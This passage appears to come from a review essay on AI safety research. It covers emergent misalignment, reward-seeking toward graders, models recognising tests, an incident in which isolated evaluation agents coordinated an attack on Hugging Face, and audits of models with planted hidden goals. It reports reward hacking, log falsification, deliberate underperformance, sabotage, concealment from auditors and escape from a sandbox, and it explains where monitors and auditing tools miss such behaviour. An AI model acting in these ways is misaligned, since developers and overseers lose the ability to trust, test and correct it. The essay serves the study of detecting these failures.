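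*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such gaps. Developers assume that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations and that it will persist when they connect the model to software that lets it act. The second assumption has received less attention, and trying thousands of new questions in a chat window doesn't test it.

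It isn't clear how widely reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the effect at the UK AI Security Institute, outside Anthropic's training system, in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*. A commenter pointed out that misalignment was low on all but one of their tests and that the error bars were fairly wide.

#### Good examples that don't contradict the bad ones

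Dubiński and colleagues examined three remedies for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. All three appeared to work on the usual test, which asks eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then reworded the questions to resemble the bad training data.

The first remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of recipes in which all the fish recipes contained something poisonous and all the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

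The training mix contained no safe fish recipes, so nothing in it contradicted the rule "behave badly when fish are involved". Adding randomly placed coins to CoinRun is different because each misplaced coin counts against moving right. A developer could make 80% or even 99% of the examples harmless without adding any that contradict the fish rule.

The researchers saw a larger effect when they trained GPT-4o on a mix of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, whether flawed code made up a small part of the mix or 90% of it. When asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% flawed code in the mix and 25.0% with 90%.

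The second remedy trains the model on good data after the bad data. After 10,000 good conversations, the rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt. This is about ten answers out of 2,400, from three trained copies that each answered eight questions 100 times, so the remedy removed most of the problem and there is little evidence for what remained.

The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected. The researchers tried this on data that had led a model to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. When they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, most copies of the model rarely or never did so in later tests. Repeating the instruction in a test brought the rate to nearly 100%. Telling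 the model never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in many cases.

The researchers doubt that a tester who hadn't seen the bad training data could guess such cues. But the developer usually has the data and can list its formats and topics, much as a CoinRun tester could list what stays the same in every level. The developer can then put each one into a test about something else. The Hitler result shows a limit of this method, because some prompts that shared only a few words with the training instruction also acted as cues.

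These experiments used supervised training on small datasets. With inoculation, misalignment under the original instruction was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers and 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. This difference may help explain why Anthropic reported reductions of 75 to 90% with the same technique in reinforcement learning.

#### Whether broader training is enough

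Other recent work gives little reason to expect variety alone to solve the problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that larger, more capable models were safer in one training environment but exploited another more harmfully. The difference came from features such as the role the prompt gave the model and hints that it could game the task. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, did predict this, but only where the exploit resembled sycophancy.

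*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a different addition to training, meant to stop models from linking reward hacking with bad behaviour. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests to teach them to cheat. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment. The researchers also trained control models in a version of the environment without the loopholes, which helps to separate the effects of cheating from those of the training method.

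Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, offer a mathematical reason why safety might carry over less well than skill. They studied a standard problem in control theory and compared the best controller for each task with the best one that also withstands disturbances. In many cases, the safe controller depends more sharply on the task. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how much the right controller can change when the task changes by a given amount:

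‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

Here f(x) is the right controller for task x. Suppose a developer copies the controller from the nearest training task. The error is guaranteed to be at most *e* only if every new task lies within e/L of a training task. Doubling *L* halves that distance, so if three numbers describe a task, covering the same range takes about eight times as many training tasks. Language models are far more complicated than these controllers, so the result only suggests that training varied enough to teach a skill may not be varied enough to teach its safe use.

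### When the proxy is the grader

Language models can also learn to do whatever the grader rewards, a proxy goal that none of the maze agents had. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces this proxy using the example of the CoinRun agent and defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower, and a model can do it from habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

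In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model returns 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar test, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

Models may distrust such hints, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

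grader gap = rate(grader prefers f) − rate(grader prefers the alternative)

where *f* is one of the two styles and each rate is how often a copy uses it. Suppose the first copy uses *f* 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of 0, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

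The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. The late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did. In one test, finishing the task required the model to break an explicit promise to a supervisor.

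To check the measure, the researchers used a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap also identified which authority each of three other models had been taught to please, at least on short Python tasks. (The next section covers audits of models with planted goals.)

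This is the closest equivalent to moving the coin when the proxy is the grader. The tester has to suspect beforehand that the grader is the proxy and be able to retrain the model. The result also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Where the comparison with mazes breaks down

The table sets these cases beside CoinRun.

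| Case | Intended goal | Proxy | Revealing situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Move right | The coin is somewhere else |
| Gopher | Answer with as few questions as possible | Ask at least one question | Nothing is unknown |
| Maths questions | Choose the correct answer | Choose A | The answer is at B, C or D |
| Safety training in chats | Behave well everywhere | Behave well in chats | The model has tools and a task |
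| Poisonous fish recipes | Behave well everywhere | Behave well unless fish or the sea comes up | An ordinary question mentions the sea |
| Grader | Do what users and developers want | Do what the grader rewards | The model believes that they disagree |

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which started with random weights and learned everything it did from the game, a language model starts its later training with skills and associations from a huge amount of text. Training on flawed code can therefore bring out behaviour that the code never contained, such as praise for Nazis. MacDiarmid and others suggest that models learn from text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. A list of what stayed constant in the later training would not reveal such links.

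Language models also go through several stages of training, each with its own rewards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, maze agents still valued objects from an earlier stage. Any proxy goal in a language model may likewise come from an earlier stage, possibly one with flawed rewards.

Finally, the right behaviour in the revealing situation may be harder to score than in CoinRun. Dubiński and colleagues used other language models to judge whether answers were misaligned, so the misalignment rates they reported depend partly on those judges. Tasks that cannot be completed are also hard to score. An honest model should report that it failed, but a program that only checks whether the task is done will give it no credit for doing so.

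### When the test itself is the cue

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In CoinRun, a test level differs from a training level only in the position of the coin, and the agent has no concept of a test. A language model, by contrast, could learn to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. Any test it recognized would then fail to reveal the proxy goal, even if the test was otherwise well designed.

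A small extension of the earlier formula shows what this costs. Suppose that every test is distinguishing and that a model misbehaves with probability *q* when it takes the situation to be real, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share *r* of the tests, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

With *q* = 0.02 and *n* = 100, the chance is 87% if the model recognizes none of the tests and 18% if it recognizes 90% of them. If it recognizes all of them, the chance is zero however many tests are run.

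A bad result in a simulation can also overstate the danger, because the model may have misbehaved on the grounds that nothing real was at stake.

#### How well models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, a project with the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about which kind it was reading. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best.

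These numbers do not give *r*. The researchers asked the models directly, which probably overestimates how often a model would notice a test without being asked, and they assumed that the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic a company sees. The choice of transcripts also mattered, since which model had written a real transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

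That last finding complicates an obvious remedy, building tests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model still affected the ratings, even when they replaced the last nine messages.

#### How training changes it

*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) follows o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on ordinary capabilities, which included no training on alignment tests. Over this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo Research and OpenAI first published this result in September 2025. The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, which the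 researchers call metagaming.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares the late stage of capabilities training with the released model.

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The score on the log test improved, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Both explanations fit the improved score, which is the same problem as in CoinRun. In a third test, an impossible coding task, reasoning about grading fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

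A forum post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. At least one is a weak example, because the model was asked whether the question was part of a process by which developers oversee it, so it had to think about oversight to answer.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test does not by itself make a model behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. By contrast, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about alignment tests influenced how often it misbehaved. A 2025 experiment by Hua and others also showed that recognizing a test can change behavior. They trained a model to act differently when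 it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it acted during tests as it did with real users.

Adjusting activations could help a developer who has access to the network, but outside testers usually lack that access. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results weren't reliable.

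### Agents that tried to understand their scorer

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify a failure outside the laboratory. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read in full. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and these were often unreliable.

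Many of the agents involved had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which worked like distinguishing levels. An agent whose goal is to solve the task and one whose goal is a passing score can behave the same way when the task is solvable, but only the second has a reason to keep looking for a way to pass when it is impossible.

The agents' behaviour fits the definition of reward-seeking. They acted on their beliefs about the scorer even when those beliefs were wrong. They expected it to check how they had reached an answer, but METR understands that it did not. They also knew they were being evaluated, and this didn't make them behave better.

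This was goal misgeneralization if the agents' earlier training rewarded only legitimate solutions, because they would then have learned to pursue the score from correct feedback, as the CoinRun agent learned to move right. If training sometimes rewarded cheating, the reward was at fault, and the agents were doing what they had been trained to do. Their behaviour in July is consistent with either explanation, and METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

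According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for outside researchers to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

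## Audits of language models that were given a hidden goal

Nobody knows for certain what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to pursue, so an investigation of them can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can make that check possible by training a language model to pursue a goal they choose and then asking auditors to find it. Like real testers, the auditors don't know the goal, whereas in the CoinRun experiments the people who designed the tests also knew the proxy.

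### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model's hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which used an open copy of the model, the model learned to exploit a series of reward-model biases that the researchers had invented, and further training taught it not to confess. In the 2026 study's baseline test, the copy never admitted to exploiting rewards.

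Because the biases were invented, an auditor couldn't recognize them from the answers alone. An auditor who noticed that the model recommended bottled water too often, for example, would still have to work out which goal explained it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden goal. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 99%. The result shows, however, that people can find a hidden goal without being told what it is.

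One method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a very long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the goal by inspecting which features were active.

### Agents as auditors

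Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden goal. A language-model agent can start afresh for every run, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents.

The first agent investigates a model with no hint about what is wrong. It solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools examined the model's activations or searched its training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a model that its developers had never seen.

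The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes to it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it. This is useful for confirming a suspicion, but the researcher must already have one. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

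An audit should also avoid flagging harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an auditing agent five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. A random guess would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this test was easier than the 2025 game.

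### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only good examples, in which the model did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

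The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any guess to be right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

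Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text out of the model:

- **Prefilling** forces the model to begin its answer with words that the auditor chooses.
- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion** drops the chat format, so that the model simply continues a piece of text.

On their own, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. They worked much better when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time for the auditor, an arrangement the researchers call scaffolding.

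| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and it knew that every model had a hidden goal. In a real audit, nine wrong guesses for each correct one would be a serious problem, and a developer would not know whether there was anything to find.

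How a model was trained affected auditors' success as much as which tool they used. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models with document training and the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

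How much repeating an audit helps depends heavily on the behaviour being sought. If each run had an independent 22.2% chance of success, five runs would include at least one success about 71% of the time. With ordinary chat, however, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model. When nearly all runs miss a behaviour, more runs of the same kind add little, and changing the tool is usually a better use of effort.

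### Behaviour and internals on the same models

AuditBench allows a direct comparison between testing a model's behaviour and looking inside it. Besides sparse autoencoders, the researchers gave the agent three kinds of internal tool. The logit lens translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. Steering adds a vector *v* to the activations *h* while the model writes:

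h′ = h + αv

For honesty steering, *v* is the difference between the model's activations on an honest and a deceptive response, and the strength α was 0.75. A second version derived *v* from prompts that tended to produce confessions. The table shows how the five internal tools changed the success rate on average, compared with ordinary chat.

| How the behaviour was planted | Milder concealment training | KTO |
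|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | about 0 | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped with the easiest models, though less than the scaffolded behavioural tools did, and made results slightly worse on the models trained with KTO. Sparse autoencoders, which had contributed to success in the 2025 game, gave little benefit on any type of model. Szablewski and colleagues also got so little usable signal from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of their main results.

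Some tools helped more in particular cases than they did on average. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 without one, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. It found this opposition in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

For the model that was positive only towards Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When made to write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried talking to it as an employee of various AI companies. The model's own output revealed which feature to vary, which solves the problem a CoinRun tester has in choosing what to change in a level. The method depends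 on the model having seen many such users in training.

The agent can also fail to use good evidence from an internal tool. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With honesty steering, the agent instead spent its time on false leads, because steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have.

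The low score for honesty steering may be due more to the vector used than to the method itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports discovery rates of about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models with a better honesty vector and a different way of applying it, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. That is about as good as scaffolded text completion on the same types of model. The test doesn't include models trained on demonstrations, on which most of the other tools had failed.

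Behavioural tests can fail too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and others in which chat access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An auditor with access to the network's internals therefore has reason to use both behavioural tests and interpretability tools, but should start with varied prompts, which require fewer resources and have the better record on AuditBench.

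### A language model in a grid world

Auditors want to know what a model pursues, but tools that examine its internals can show what information it contains. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using an environment much like the mazes described earlier. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position. They prompted it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. Nobody had planted a hidden goal in the model.

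#### Comparing its moves with the best ones

When the agent can see the whole grid, a standard search algorithm can calculate every optimal move. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in grids without obstacles to 66.6% in the most maze-like.

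They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes move the goal without making the task harder or easier, so they would expose an agent that always headed for one corner. None of them made a significant difference. A tester could run this check without suspecting a particular proxy.

Another test gave a result similar to the one from keys and chests. The researchers placed a key in grids with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes overall, but 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a weak proxy that came from the model's earlier training,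 and a list of the prompt's contents would not have explained it.

#### What the probes decoded

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. One of Arghal and colleagues' probes predicted what was in each square of the grid with about 70% accuracy, and up to 75.7% in 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurry. The probe recovered walls poorly, but its top prediction for the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

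A second type of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations recorded before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, with all five correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60% during the reasoning. The researchers think reasoning shifts the network from representing the surroundings to choosing the next move.

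They also checked whether the decoded maps could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, which parallels the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal. The figure probably overstates how many mistakes the maps explain, because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal in an open grid, so a random move would often fit the decoded map. Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid better than they matched the decoded one.

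#### Why a decoded location is not a goal

The probes decoded the goal square's location from the network's activations, but a model told to avoid that square would need the same information. As with the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network, researchers still have to show that this information affects the model's behavior and leads it towards the goal.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the information affects the model's moves by swapping activations between runs, as researchers had done with the maze network. They paired grids in which the goal or the agent was in different places and no move was optimal in both. In 456 attempts, replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move. Replacing them in all layers at once changed the move when the swap was made at the grid's description or just before the model's answer. Swapping activations between grids with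 the same optimal move left the model's move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure itself did not disrupt the model.

So the map that a probe reads from one layer does not by itself determine the model's move. The information could be spread across many layers, as the researchers believe. Replacing every layer can't show whether they are right, because it comes close to giving the model a different grid. The best evidence in this study that the model pursues the goal square is still behavioural, since the model went to the square's new position after the researchers moved it.

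### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

A method that finds planted goals is useful only if it also finds goals that arise by accident in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted goals also helps with accidental ones. There are reasons to think that tests on planted goals could either overstate or understate how well a tool finds accidental ones.

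#### Reasons that planted goals may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a small, concentrated set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and others, which found that such training changes a small and readable part of the network. A goal that developed gradually over months of varied training might not cause such a change.

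Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a quirk is trained into a model affects how easy the model is to audit. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Without this adjustment, a model might be easier to audit only because its quirk was more obvious.

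The most realistic of the seven ways of instilling a quirk mixed it into one stage of the model's original training. Activation oracles and steering nearly always did worst or second worst on these models. In another experiment, the researchers trained fresh models on the output of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the copies. The rate was 5.6% for copies of models that had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The quirk may have been harder to identify in the copies because they learned it from ordinary-looking answers, while the original models learned from text in an unnatural style, which left traces of its own.

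The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted. Auditors of real systems often have no such version, because one may never have existed. It is less clear that mixing unrelated data into the training makes a quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

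The AuditBench models learned to deny their behaviour, but their training also included examples that kept them displaying it. A model that recognized an audit and behaved well throughout would be much harder to catch with behavioural tests.

#### Reasons that planted goals may be harder to find

Training for a single behaviour can damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour from an auditor. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to hold a conversation (0.61). Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that regained more of their abilities. A goal that arises naturally in an undamaged model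 could therefore be easier to detect, at least with this tool.

These findings don't settle which effect is larger. The copies in Szablewski and colleagues' study were generally harder to read with the logit lens too, so the choice of tool doesn't explain the difference. Both studies found that the way a model was trained affects how well a tool works on it, so a success rate from one collection of models can't be assumed to hold for another.

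A planted behaviour may also be too weak for an auditor to have a fair chance of finding it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3 14B without the added training. Only seven passed. Some audits may therefore have failed because the behaviour was barely present, although this check covered the smaller Qwen models and the success rates above come from Llama models.

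Developers also trained the models with planted goals not to reveal them. An agent with an accidental proxy goal, like the one in CoinRun, has had no such training and shows the proxy when tested on a level that separates it from the intended goal.

Auditing agents have found some behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent detected that Claude 4 models tended to drift into a state that the company calls "spiritual bliss" and describes in its published assessment of those models. The agent found 7 out of 10 planted behaviours, but no such rate can be calculated for Claude 4 because nobody knows how many behaviours there were to find.
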